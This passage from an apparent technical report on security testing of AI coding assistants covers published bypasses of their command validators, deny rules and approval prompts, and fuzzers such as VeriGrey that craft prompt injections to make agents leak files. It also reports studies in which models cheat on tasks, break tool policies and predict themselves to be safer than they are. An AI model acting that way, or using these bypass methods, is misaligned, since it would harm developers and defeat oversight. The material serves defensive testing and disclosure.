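This advantage did not extend to the behaviour most relevant to guardrails. When Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict if a model would give up an answer under pressure from the user, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. The models also failed to predict properties of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, and a coding session is far longer than a film review.

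Several later papers question whether a self-prediction advantage proves introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with access to its internal state should beat another model that has the same external information. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that even this advantage could reflect differences between the two models, such as their training data. A related explanation is that models predict similar models well, and every model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that found no further advantage after accounting for similarity.

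The newer evidence in favour includes *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which tested models without training them for the task. The models had to predict a particular word of their own response, predict their eventual choice in an ethical dilemma, identify which version of a question had produced a response, and guess a secret word from clues they had written themselves. On average, models did better on their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021). The result counts against the view that self-prediction always needs special training, but it doesn't rule out the similarity explanation, and none of the four tasks involves permissions.

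Models' predictions of their own refusals are more relevant to testers, and their reported accuracy is high. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests, each with two paraphrases, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For some models, confidence ratings were a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. GPT-5.2 gave the highest confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

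Much of this accuracy may come from the requests themselves. The study did not compare the models' predictions about themselves with predictions by other models. Gondil reports that models refused 0.3% of the "borderline" requests and 57% of the "likely harmful" ones. If they also answered nearly all of the safer requests and refused nearly all of the clearly harmful ones, a rule that predicts refusal for the two most harmful levels and compliance for the rest would be right about 93% of the time, without consulting any model. Accuracy also depends on how refusal is defined. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8% when only complete refusals counted.

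The broadest study includes the missing comparisons, and its results are largely negative. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models on nine evaluations of behaviour such as yielding to pressure, cheating on a task and breaking policy while using tools. For each situation in an evaluation, they measured how often the model showed the behaviour and asked it to predict that rate. They then calculated the correlation between the measured and predicted rates, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relation.

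| What the prediction used | Average correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model's own answer, with the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The same model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

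Asking a model about "you" produced no more accurate predictions than asking about AI agents in general. It also introduced a bias. When high rates meant harmful behaviour, the models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not measurably better at predicting their own behaviour. Direct self-report scored +0.01 and +0.08 on the two evaluations of policy violations by tool-using agents, which are the closest to a coding assistant's work. Most of the variation in those two evaluations was specific to the individual model, so a model with self-knowledge would have had something to report.

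The findings of Gondil and of Blandfort and Pawar are compatible. A model can predict that it will refuse an obviously harmful request, because AI assistants generally do. It is much worse at identifying the situations where it behaves differently from other assistants. Auditors of a particular product need to know about those differences.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reached a similar conclusion about models' access to their own internal states. In earlier experiments, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from those states. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels as well or better, so the models' success didn't require introspection.

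The same reasoning applies to permissions. An assistant that correctly says it may not delete files outside the project could have guessed this from the question. A better test is to add a rule nobody could guess to the harness's settings on a test machine, such as a ban on a harmless program with a made-up name. The tester keeps the settings file out of the model's reach. If the assistant reports every guessable rule but misses the arbitrary one, its answers probably come from general knowledge of such products.

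### Why testers ask anyway

Asking is still worthwhile because it takes little effort. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, 33 of the 41 models described their instructions after a single request. The answer may point to a mode or a tool that the tester had overlooked, and checking a wrong lead does no harm. The assistant's answers are most useful for text in its context, because it can quote a line that the tester can then find. They are least useful for the validator, unless the model has read the documentation or the code.

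The form of the question also matters. Blandfort and Pawar found that models did better when comparing two situations (+0.22) than when estimating a rate from a description (+0.04). Asking "Which of these two commands is more likely to need my approval?" may therefore produce better leads than asking "How strict are you?" Nobody has tested this on permission rules, and the tester still has to run both commands to check the answer.

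### Inverse prompting

One well-known case seems to show that an assistant can reveal far more about its guardrails than these studies suggest. Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, found two serious flaws in an early version of Claude Code, and Anthropic fixed them. He calls his method "inverse prompting" and writes that Claude helped him attack Claude Code.

Claude Code was not open source, but its program code was on Beber's machine in a form that is hard to read. By his own account, he used Claude inside a different product, the code editor Cursor, to learn how to unpack that code, and a separate tool then produced a readable version. He questioned Claude about the result and had it suggest test inputs, which he refined by trial and error. Claude's answers were not a self-report, since they could draw on the validator's actual rules, which Beber had given it.

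The work was therefore not purely black-box, and it is better evidence for using AI to read code than for asking an assistant about itself. One of the two discoveries depended even less on the model's knowledge of Claude Code, because Beber had already found the same kind of flaw in another Anthropic product and checked for it first. Another company's model might have read the unpacked code just as well, but Beber does not report testing one.

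## Flaws reported in released products

When a vendor confirms a security flaw in its product, it usually publishes an advisory, a short notice that gives the affected versions, the possible harm and the fix. Many flaws also get a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue. An advisory proves that a guardrail in a released product failed, and the vendor's confirmation makes it stronger evidence than a tester's claim alone. However, it doesn't show how common such failures are.

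### Four flaws in Claude Code

Four advisories that Anthropic published between August and December 2025 show different ways in which a validator can fail.

| Flaw | Class | What an attacker could do | Repaired in (all earlier versions affected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54794 | Path check that compared text instead of locations | Reach files outside the project folder | 0.2.111 |
| CVE-2025-55284 | Allowlist that was too broad | Read a file and send its contents over the network without a prompt | 1.0.4 |
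| CVE-2025-54795 | Error in reading a command | Run an untrusted command without a prompt | 1.0.20 |
| CVE-2025-66032 | Errors in reading a command | Run arbitrary code despite the check for read-only commands | 1.0.93 |

To exploit any of these flaws, an attacker had to get text into the model's context, usually through prompt injection. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's advisory in a public database, adds that the path flaw also required a folder whose name began with the project folder's name, or the ability to create one. This is the same error as in the second row of the toy path check above, and it has the same remedy.

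NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* attributes the second flaw to the allowlist, which treated too much as safe even when the validator misread nothing. The other two flaws arose from misreading. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) credits the third to Elad Beber of Cymulate, who also reported the path flaw and found both with inverse prompting. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported the fourth, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025). The official record of that flaw, MITRE's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which lists a proof of concept but no active attacks and rates the technical impact as total.

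All four fixes went out through automatic updates. Anthropic has also withdrawn every version before 1.0.24 and forced their users to update, so the first three flaws no longer affect anyone. The fourth could still affect users who update manually and are on a version between 1.0.24 and 1.0.93.

Advisories usually carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Two versions of the system are in use, and they can put the same flaw in different categories.

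| Flaw | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54794 | 9.1, critical | 7.7, high |
| CVE-2025-55284 | 7.5, high | 7.1, high |
| CVE-2025-54795 | 9.8, critical | 8.7, high |
| CVE-2025-66032 | 8.8, high | 8.7, high |

The last two rows show how much a score depends on the person assigning it. Both flaws let an attacker run commands, and both advisories state the same condition for harm. Both have the same score under the newer system. Under the older one, the scorers entered identical values except on whether a user has to do something for the attack to work. They answered "no" for the first flaw, which scored 9.8, and "yes" for the second, which scored 8.8. Either answer is defensible for an attack that succeeds when a developer asks an assistant to read a malicious file.

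OSV, a database of flaws in open-source packages, lists two more advisories about misread commands. *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025), published in September, describes another parsing error that let a command skip the approval prompt. *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025), published in November, describes a command that passed the read-only check and could write to any file. With the two in the table, that makes four such advisories in five months.

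### From forbidden options to permitted forms

One reason for such a series is that a program's options can change what it does, so its name says little. A validator that approves some uses of a program can handle its options in two ways:

```python
def forbid_dangerous(options):
    return "ask" if any(o in DANGEROUS for o in options) else "allow"

def permit_known_safe(options):
    return "allow" if all(o in KNOWN_SAFE for o in options) else "ask"
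```

The first function allows anything its author did not think to forbid, while the second prompts the user about anything its author has not checked. Suppose an invented program called `show` displays files, and the validator's author knows about two of its options. `--number`, which numbers the lines, is on the safe list, and `--output`, which writes a file, is on the dangerous list.

| Option | Effect | Forbid dangerous options | Permit known-safe options |
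|---|---|---|---|
| `--number` | Numbers the lines | Allow | Allow |
| `--output` | Writes a file | Ask | Ask |
| `--wide`, which the author overlooked | Changes the layout | Allow | Ask, needlessly |
| `--log`, which a later release added | Writes a file | Allow, wrongly | Ask |

With the first design, an oversight can let a forbidden action through, and an update to `show` can make the validator unsafe even if the validator's own code hasn't changed. With the second, an oversight causes an unnecessary prompt. These prompts add up, as ShellPlan's results on recorded sessions showed, but users notice them and complain, while a false allow goes unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

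Claude Code already had an allowlist of safe commands, but CVE-2025-55284 shows that its entries were too coarse. Entries have to describe particular forms of a command, including its options. The validator must also split the text into options exactly as the shell and the program will. Otherwise it compares the wrong options with the list, and even precise entries don't help.

Anthropic's advisory for CVE-2025-66032 doesn't describe how the company repaired the validator. According to Matins (2026), a newsletter that summarises Anthropic's release notes, a later change stopped a user's broad rule allowing the file-search program `find` from covering the options that delete files or start other programs. Users who had relied on the rule for those options now see a prompt. This is safer, but it still depends on a list of dangerous options, so it would miss any that nobody had listed.

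### A flaw that leaked code made easier to find

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally shipped a debugging file with Claude Code that let outsiders reconstruct the program's source, about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Within days, the security company Adversa AI reported a flaw in the deny rules. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* traces the flaw to a performance problem. Long compound commands had frozen the interface, so Anthropic limited how many parts of a command the validator would analyse. When a command exceeded the limit, Claude Code skipped the deny rules and showed a general approval prompt, so the user had no way of knowing that the command contained something a deny rule would have blocked.

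The reasoning, given in a code comment, was that legitimate commands are never that long and that asking the user is a safe default. The first assumption is reasonable for commands that developers write, but an attacker can use prompt injection to influence a command's length. The second looks weak because users approve nearly all permission prompts.

Whether this counts as a bypass depends on the definition. Li's definition requires the validator to return "allow", and here it returned "ask". But a developer who writes a deny rule wants the action blocked whatever anyone clicks, and Anthropic's documentation describes deny rules that way, so the guardrail failed to enforce the documented policy. Adversa also found that the model itself refused some obviously malicious commands, although a better disguised attack might have got past it.

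A black-box tester could have found the flaw by placing a forbidden command in longer and longer chains of harmless ones and checking whether the tool began asking for approval instead of blocking it, but the tester would have had to suspect that length mattered. Anyone reading the leaked code could see both the limit and the reason for it, so the leak also helped attackers find the flaw faster. SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* reports that Anthropic already had an internal fix, based on a different parser, but had not yet released it. Anthropic has since released a fix, according to VPN Central's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains*.

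### Successive repairs and payment per bug

Elad Meged of Novee Security tested assistants that run without a person watching. His main target was Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code automatically on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. A stranger can post a bug report there, and the assistant may read it before any human does. In the setup he tested, the assistant could also publish its output publicly.

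Meged told Help Net Security that each repair closed the specific hole he had reported and thereby changed the boundary between safe and unsafe. He used the new boundary to work out where to look next. In the last round he could still extract secrets through a channel that none of the earlier fixes had closed and that needed no connection to an attacker's server. He doesn't call the repairs careless, and he says each round of attacks was harder to detect than the one before.

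One of Novee's findings has a public record, CVE-2026-54316. According to Wiz, a cloud-security company with a database of flaws, Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages had a list of approved sites that included an entire hosting site where attackers could publish their own pages. The assistant could therefore send data out without a permission prompt. GitLab lists every version from 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163 as affected. The flaw scores 9.1 under the older version of CVSS and 6.0 (medium) under the newer one. It is the same kind of flaw as CVE-2025-55284, an allowlist with overly broad entries, whose advisory came out about ten months earlier.

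Meged found related weaknesses in other vendors' products. In Google's Gemini CLI, the harness did not enforce a restriction the operator had configured, and Google's advisory carries the maximum severity score of 10. In OpenAI's Codex, one stage of an automated job could leave files that the next stage trusted. He argues that in all these cases the harness checked an action once, and later stages relied on that check after the circumstances had changed. For example, a command that only reads a file is harmless if the output stays on the developer's machine, but it leaks the file if the next stage posts the output publicly. He recommends checking again wherever an action's result is used.

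This account supports Meged's objection to payment per bug. A researcher who suspects a common cause may earn more by reporting three examples in turn than by explaining the cause once. A vendor could pay extra for reports that identify a cause, or pay the same researcher to attack the fix before its release, much as Apollo retested auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. But a redesign takes longer than a patch, and users need protection in the meantime. Meged prefers Google's handling because the company called its fix an "Update to the Trust Model", which describes the problem as one of design.

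The advisories offer some independent support. In October 2025, Anthropic fixed a flaw that let links to other locations bypass a user's deny rules. OSV (2025) lists the flaw as low severity. In February 2026, Anthropic published an advisory for the same class of flaw (GitLab, *CVE-2026-25724*, 2026). But repeated advisories don't prove that Anthropic's repairs are worse than anyone else's, because they also show that people kept testing and that Anthropic kept publishing the results.

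### GhostApproval

Vendors also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, from July 2026, describes approval prompts that mislead the user. A malicious project contains a link that looks like an ordinary settings file but leads to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. The assistant proposes to edit the settings file, the user agrees, and the harness changes the sensitive file instead. In the worst case, the attacker gains lasting remote access to the machine. Wiz found versions of this problem in six assistants. The table shows what the user saw and how long each vendor took after Wiz's report.

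| Product | What the user saw | Outcome by July 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the change | Repaired after 83 days |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | Repaired after 85 days |
| Cursor | A proposed edit with the link's name | Repaired after 98 days |
| Augment | Nothing | No repair after 146 days |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the change | No repair after 128 days |
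| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Report rejected |

Amazon Q, Augment and Windsurf had no working approval step for these edits, because they made the change before the user could approve it. In the other three, the prompt worked but named the wrong file. The clearest case was Claude Code. In Wiz's test, the model's reasoning correctly identified the link's target, but the harness built the prompt from the requested name, so the user never saw the target.

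Wiz rated the problem's severity high in Amazon Q and critical in Antigravity, Cursor, Augment and Windsurf. Amazon and Cursor issued CVEs. Anthropic replied that the case fell "outside our current threat model", meaning the set of attacks it commits to defending against. The user has to confirm that the folder is trustworthy before a session starts, and in this case also approved the edit. Wiz objects that approval means nothing if the prompt hides what the user is approving.

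Anthropic's argument has some merit. Datadog Security Labs warns that an unfamiliar project may be able to run code as soon as the developer trusts it, even before the first request, so an attacker who controls a trusted folder may not need a misleading link. The rejection also doesn't contradict Anthropic's advisories about links and deny rules, because in those cases the assistant read a file the user had forbidden it to access, whereas here the user gave permission.

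But Anthropic has itself accepted that consent depends on accurate wording. An earlier advisory, reproduced by GitLab, acknowledges that the question "Do you trust the files in this folder?" did not properly explain that agreeing let Claude Code execute files there without asking again, and Anthropic rewrote the warning. In March 2026, OSV (2026) listed a high-severity flaw that could put users into a permissive mode without showing them the trust question at all. Wiz has the better case on the prompt itself, because showing the real location requires no extra effort from the user, and without it even a careful user can't make the right decision. Even an accurate prompt doesn't guarantee a safe decision, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

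Claude Code now warns about such links, so the two companies disagree less than the rejection suggests, but they differ on when the warnings began. Anthropic told Wiz that the warning shipped in version 2.1.32 on February 5, 2026, nine days before Wiz's report, as a result of an internal review. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and says that versions from 2.1.173 onward resolve links and warn the user. Perhaps the early warning did not cover the case that Wiz tested. Anyone could check this by running the same harmless test on all three versions.

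Wiz published the flaw while Augment and Windsurf still had no fix. This warned their users but also showed attackers which products to target. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz. Google is one of the six vendors and competes with the others. Wiz rated the flaw in Google's own product critical, but the ownership is still relevant to its praise for the vendors that fixed the flaw.

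### Counting flaws across products

The largest public count comes from *Bad Vibes*, a talk at Black Hat Asia in 2026 by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They looked for the same kinds of flaw in many assistants. The figures below show how many findings they reported to vendors.

| Product | Command validation | File access | Sandbox | All findings | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
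| Claude Code | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 3 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| OpenAI Codex | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Kiro (Amazon) | 4 | 5 | – | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Antigravity (Google) | – | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| VS Code Copilot (Microsoft) | 1 | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Roo Code | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 2 |
| Windsurf | – | 3 | – | 3 | 0 |
| Amp | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 0 |
| Cline | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 2 |
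| Eleven others, one finding each | 7 | 4 | – | 11 | 6 |
| Sum of the rows | 26 | 42 | 13 | 81 | 17 |

The counts in the slides are slightly inconsistent, but not enough to affect any conclusion. The printed total for file access is 43, although the rows add up to 42. With that 43, the printed totals come to 82 findings and 17 CVEs, while the closing slides give "81+" reports and 18 CVEs.

The survey is good evidence that the problems are widespread, since two people found flaws in 22 listed products and report that each type of flaw turned up in many of them. The table doesn't show that Claude Code is the least safe product, or rank the others by safety, because the slides don't give the time spent on each product or the number of tests that found nothing. If the researchers had spent 100 hours on one assistant and found ten flaws, and five hours on another and found two, the second would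 have yielded flaws four times as fast. Popular products also attract more testers, and those that pay rewards attract more still. A product without a sandbox can't have a flaw listed in the sandbox column, so it might look better for lacking that protection.

Counting CVEs is a worse way to compare products. Cline has two and Codex has none, although the researchers reported two findings in Cline and ten in Codex. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman say that most large vendors fixed flaws quickly but were slow to assign CVEs. Ten of the 17 CVEs in their tables were still unpublished at the time of the talk, so a buyer searching the public catalogue would have found only seven for 81 findings. Similarly, Cursor got a CVE for GhostApproval, but Claude Code got none because Anthropic did not accept the report. Adding up counts from different sources is also unreliable, because several researchers may have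 reported the same flaw.

Palo Alto Networks, Wiz, Novee, Cymulate and Adversa all sell security products or services, and alarming findings help them sell, so they have a reason to emphasise severity and little reason to publish tests that a product passed. That doesn't make their individual findings false, particularly those the product's vendor has confirmed and fixed. Product vendors have a reason to play down severity, and Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that not all of them accept prompt injection leading to code execution as a severe problem. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor nevertheless paid the pair around $50,000 in total, an average of roughly $1,000 for each of the 48 findings involving these companies.

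A fairer comparison would run the same test on every product. GhostApproval comes close, because one team reported one class of flaw to six vendors within about three weeks. The vendors' response times give some indication of how they handle reports, but they cover only that class and don't reflect flaws that nobody has reported. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman warn that when an assistant has few CVEs, the reason is probably not a lack of flaws, and they advise developers to run any assistant inside a container or a virtual machine.

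## Fuzzing the validator and fuzzing the assistant

A fuzzer generates and runs its own inputs. It can try many thousands of commands in a day, while a person testing by hand might try a few hundred. It can test the validator alone or the whole assistant, including the model, but tests of the whole assistant are slow and expensive.

### How a fuzzer works

The following simplified loop fuzzes a validator:

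```python
while time_remains():
    seed = choose(corpus)                    # 1. seed
    test = mutate(seed)                      # 2. mutation
    answer, branches = run(validator, test)  # 3. execution
    if branches - seen:                      # 4. feedback
        corpus.append(test)
        seen |= branches
    if is_wrong(answer, test):               # 5. oracle
        report(test)
```

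A seed is an existing input, such as an everyday command. Mutation changes it slightly, for example by inserting a character or joining it to another seed. The fuzzer then runs the validator on the new input. Feedback determines whether the fuzzer keeps the input as a seed for later mutations, and the oracle determines whether the validator's result was wrong. The fuzzer may keep an input even if the result was right, because the input may have reached code that no earlier input had reached.

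Purely random fuzzing has no feedback step and rarely gets far. Suppose the interesting part of a validator runs only when a command begins with `cat` and a space. With 95 printable characters, about one random string in 81 million begins that way. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which branches each input runs. If the validator compares one character at a time, each correct character reaches a new branch, and the fuzzer keeps that input. If the fuzzer always changes the next character, it needs about 95 attempts per character, or 380 in all. According to *NeuronFuzz* (2026), such fuzzers also give more "energy" to seeds that reach new code, which makes the fuzzer more likely to pick them for mutation. *SDLLMFuzz* (2026) calls this grey-box form the dominant approach to finding vulnerabilities.

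However, when a validator looks up the whole word `cat` in a list, a fuzzer gets no feedback for having only the first letter right. A grammar-based fuzzer avoids this problem by building well-formed commands from the rules of the shell's language. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) goes further and asks whether input generators that AI agents write for a specific program could make coverage guidance and mutation unnecessary.

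Felici, Pozzi and Furia (2024) compared their grammar-based fuzzer, ShellFuzzer, with AFL++, a popular coverage-guided fuzzer, on the mksh shell. ShellFuzzer generates some scripts that are certain to be valid and others that are certain to be invalid, so the researchers knew in advance which ones the shell should accept and which it should reject. They gave AFL++ the grammar for valid scripts and the same 12 hours per run. But AFL++ also changes scripts freely, so nobody could tell which ones were still valid, and the researchers could use it only to look for memory errors.

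| | ShellFuzzer | AFL++ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of the shell's branches reached | 38% | 44% |
| Confirmed memory errors | 2 | 4 |
| Confirmed logic errors | 5 | 0 |
| Most times that one run wrecked its test environment | 0 | 8 |

AFL++ reached more of the code but found fewer bugs because it could not detect logic errors, a category that includes wrong permission decisions.

### Comparing the validator with the shell

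Fuzzing still relies largely on crashes to reveal bugs, according to *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026). A crash is the wrong oracle for a validator, because a validator that allows a forbidden command returns "allow" without crashing. A crash may even be harmless if the harness blocks any command it gets no answer for. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification*, a 2026 draft for the parser behind permission checks in its Copilot software, forbids uncaught errors in the parser. A fuzzer that looks for crashes could test that requirement, but it would miss forbidden commands that the validator allows.

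Differential testing provides a better oracle. The developer gives the same text to the validator and the real shell, then looks for disagreements. The shell runs in a disposable environment because generated commands can delete files.

```python
for text in generate(grammar, 100_000):
    predicted = validator_reading(text)      # programs the validator finds in the text
    started = run_in_fresh_container(text)   # programs the shell actually starts
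    if started - predicted:
        save(text)
```

Suppose an invented validator splits its input at every semicolon and knows no other rule:

| Generated text | Programs the validator finds | Programs the shell starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls; date` | `ls`, `date` | `ls`, `date` | Agreement |
| `ls "a; b"` | `ls`, `b"` | `ls` | At worst, a needless prompt |
| `ls && date` | `ls` | `ls`, `date` | Saved, because the validator missed a program |

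The test saves only the last case, because there the validator did not detect a program and so never checked it. If `ls` had failed, the shell would not have started `date`, and the test would have missed this error.

Comparing the two readings finds only parsing errors. It misses harmful options of a program that both readings identify correctly, so a second test has to compare the validator's decision with the command's effects. Li's test system, ParseGap, does this. Monitors in its container record which programs start and which files change, both inside the project and in two locations outside it.

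Li counted 15 flaws in the guardrails of the eight assistants, after merging those with the same cause. Seven were parsing errors, so comparing readings alone could have exposed about half of the flaws. Five involved program options, environment variables or redirecting output to a file. One let a user's rule override a required prompt, and two concerned the sandbox or the classification of dangerous commands. Li reported the flaws privately and withheld the inputs that trigger the unrepaired ones.

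The shell used for comparison can have bugs too. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) reports errors in two real shells and ten errors in the official POSIX test suite. Shell bugs are less of a problem for testing a validator than they might seem, because they also affect what a command does on a user's machine. The developer should therefore test with the same shell and version that users have. Finding no failures with Bash doesn't cover users whose assistant runs commands in Zsh.

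GitHub's specification instead tests the parser against written rules. For example, extra spaces around an operator must not change the command names that the parser finds. The specification also recommends running the same tests on every implementation of the parser and requiring identical results. These tests are fast and need no shell, but if the written rules differ from Bash, every implementation can pass and still be wrong. GitHub warns that the parser's output does not prove that a command is safe.

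Differential fuzzing has already exposed this kind of flaw in another security tool. Many machine-learning models are distributed as Python pickle files, which can run code when loaded. Sites such as Hugging Face scan the files first, but the scanners can depend on a different parser from the one that loads the file. In *PickleFuzzer*, Applegate and Kellas (2026) generated valid files from a grammar and compared the errors and internal state of three official parsers. They found 14 discrepancies, though they don't claim the list is complete. Four of these could hide malicious content from a scanner.

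A fuzzer can produce far more reports than anyone can read. In the main ShellFuzzer experiment, three runs raised 203,460 alerts, which automatic grouping reduced to 11 distinct ones. Eight were real problems, and the shell's maintainers confirmed seven. Felici and colleagues also shortened the failing scripts automatically, cutting those in one group from an average of 566 lines to four. *The HTTP Garden* (2024), a differential fuzzer for web servers, groups inputs by which servers disagree about them, since inputs that split the servers the same way probably trigger the same bug. A developer with several validators could group disagreements in the same way.

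### Mutated commands and commands from the manual

Li's study allows a rough comparison between a fuzzer and a person who knows the allowlisted programs' manuals. The inputs included 2,685 mutated commands with forbidden effects, the 55 commands that misuse allowlisted programs, and 161 harmless read-only commands. Li based the 55 misuse commands on the programs' manuals.

| Product | Mutated commands allowed | Commands from manuals allowed | Harmless commands not allowed |
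|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 48.7% | 80.0% | 0% (different settings) |
| Qwen Code | 30.4% | 85.5% | 1.9% |
| Roo Code | 28.0% | 74.5% | 2.5% |
| OpenCode | 10.3% | 74.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 6.9% | 74.5% | 3.7% |
| Continue | 3.9% | 16.4% | 11.2% |
| Mistral Vibe | 3.9% | 36.4% | 17.4% |
| Codex | 3.6% | 70.9% | 23.0% |

Every validator allowed a larger share of the commands from manuals than of the mutated ones, but the mutated commands produced more failures in total. Codex, for example, allowed about 97 mutated commands and 39 from the manuals. Mutated commands resemble each other, though, so the 97 failures may come from only a few flaws. The 55 commands from manuals all target one weakness, so the table doesn't prove that a person beats a fuzzer in general.

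Better parsing alone doesn't block all the commands taken from manuals. An early version of ShellPlan, Li's alternative validator, had no rules for individual programs' options and allowed 32 of the 55 commands.

A fuzzer without a list of a program's options is unlikely to generate them by chance. Eight lowercase letters can form about 209 billion option names, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take more than six years. Coverage feedback from the validator doesn't help if the validator's author overlooked the option, because the validator has no code for it and a correct guess reaches no new branch. A person can find the option in the manual within minutes and see that it writes a file.

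The obvious solution is to give the fuzzer the manual's list of options. Li did something similar to check ShellPlan's rules against the real programs. A script tried 1,213 options to see whether ShellPlan and the program agreed on which ones take the next word as their value. An earlier round found nine disagreements, and the last found none. A machine is better than a person at exhaustive checks like this, and at trying combinations of quotes and nested commands that no manual lists, but a person still has to decide which documented effects the policy forbids.

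### Fuzzing the whole assistant

A validator's check can be extremely fast. ShellPlan's took a median of 0.035 milliseconds on ordinary commands, or about 28,000 checks per second, although running the real shell for comparison takes much longer. Each test of a whole assistant lasts as long as the model takes to work through a task, often with many tool calls, so a fuzzer gets far fewer attempts and needs to get more information from each one.

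*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adapts grey-box fuzzing to this problem. Its fuzzer writes prompt injections, which one of the assistant's tools returns while the assistant is working on an honest user's request. The test checks whether the assistant then carries out an attacker's goal, such as sending a secret file to a website.

Code coverage is a poor guide here because the model makes the important decisions. New branches usually mean new behaviour in an ordinary program, but according to Zhang and colleagues, an assistant can run the same harness code whether it reads a file or writes one. Coverage would not change if the assistant switched from reading to writing, even though the difference matters greatly to the user. Feedback that records only success or failure doesn't help much either, since most early attempts fail and all failures look alike.

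VeriGrey instead records the tools the assistant calls, with their arguments, in order. It starts with one simple injection, or seed, for each of the attacker's goals. Then it repeatedly picks a seed and has a language model rewrite it to fit the user's task better, giving the model the tool calls from the previous attempt. If the new injection achieves its goal, VeriGrey reports it. If it fails but leads to a new sequence of tool calls, VeriGrey keeps it as a seed.

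The number of rewrites a seed gets depends on how new its tool calls were. It gets one for a new tool, one for a new step from one tool to the next, and one for a new sequence. In this invented example, earlier runs produced the sequences "search, read, edit" and "search, edit", and the arguments are left out:

| Tool calls in the new run | New tool? | New step? | New sequence? | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
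| Search, read, run a command | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Read, search, edit | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Search, read | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Search, edit | No | No | No | Not kept |

An injection that gets the assistant to run a command it hasn't run before may still fail, but it is closer to many attackers' goals than one that changes nothing. Recording each command's arguments helps distinguish reading a source file from reading a password file, but it can also make trivially different commands look new.

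This method needs a record of the tool calls but no access to the model. Zhang and colleagues added code to the assistant to record the calls. If a closed product can export a log of its tool calls, as Codex can, an outside tester might be able to use that log instead.

### What VeriGrey found

The main experiment used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in which an assistant handles email, messaging, travel bookings and bank payments. None of the tasks involves coding. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate campaign for each of 97 user tasks, with up to 100 runs of the assistant and an average of 8.7 attacker goals per campaign. They compared VeriGrey with a black-box fuzzer that ignored tool calls.

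| Model | Goals achieved, black-box | Goals achieved, VeriGrey | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

The "33%" improvement in the paper's summary is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, VeriGrey achieved about 88% more goals with GPT-4.1, but the gains with the other two models were much smaller.

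The black-box fuzzer was the researchers' own reconstruction of AgentVigil, an earlier tool whose code was not available, so the original might have done better or worse. It also rewrote its injections without fitting them to the user's task, so only part of VeriGrey's improvement comes from feedback. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues switched off one part of VeriGrey at a time, using GPT-4.1. Without feedback from tool calls, the success rate fell by 11.1 points to 59.6%. Without fitting injections to the user's task, it fell by 26.7 points (the paper prints 25.8) to 44.0%. Fitting the injections therefore mattered more overall, but feedback was important for the hardest goals, which usually take more steps. Without it, success on those goals fell by half, from 43.3% to 21.6%.

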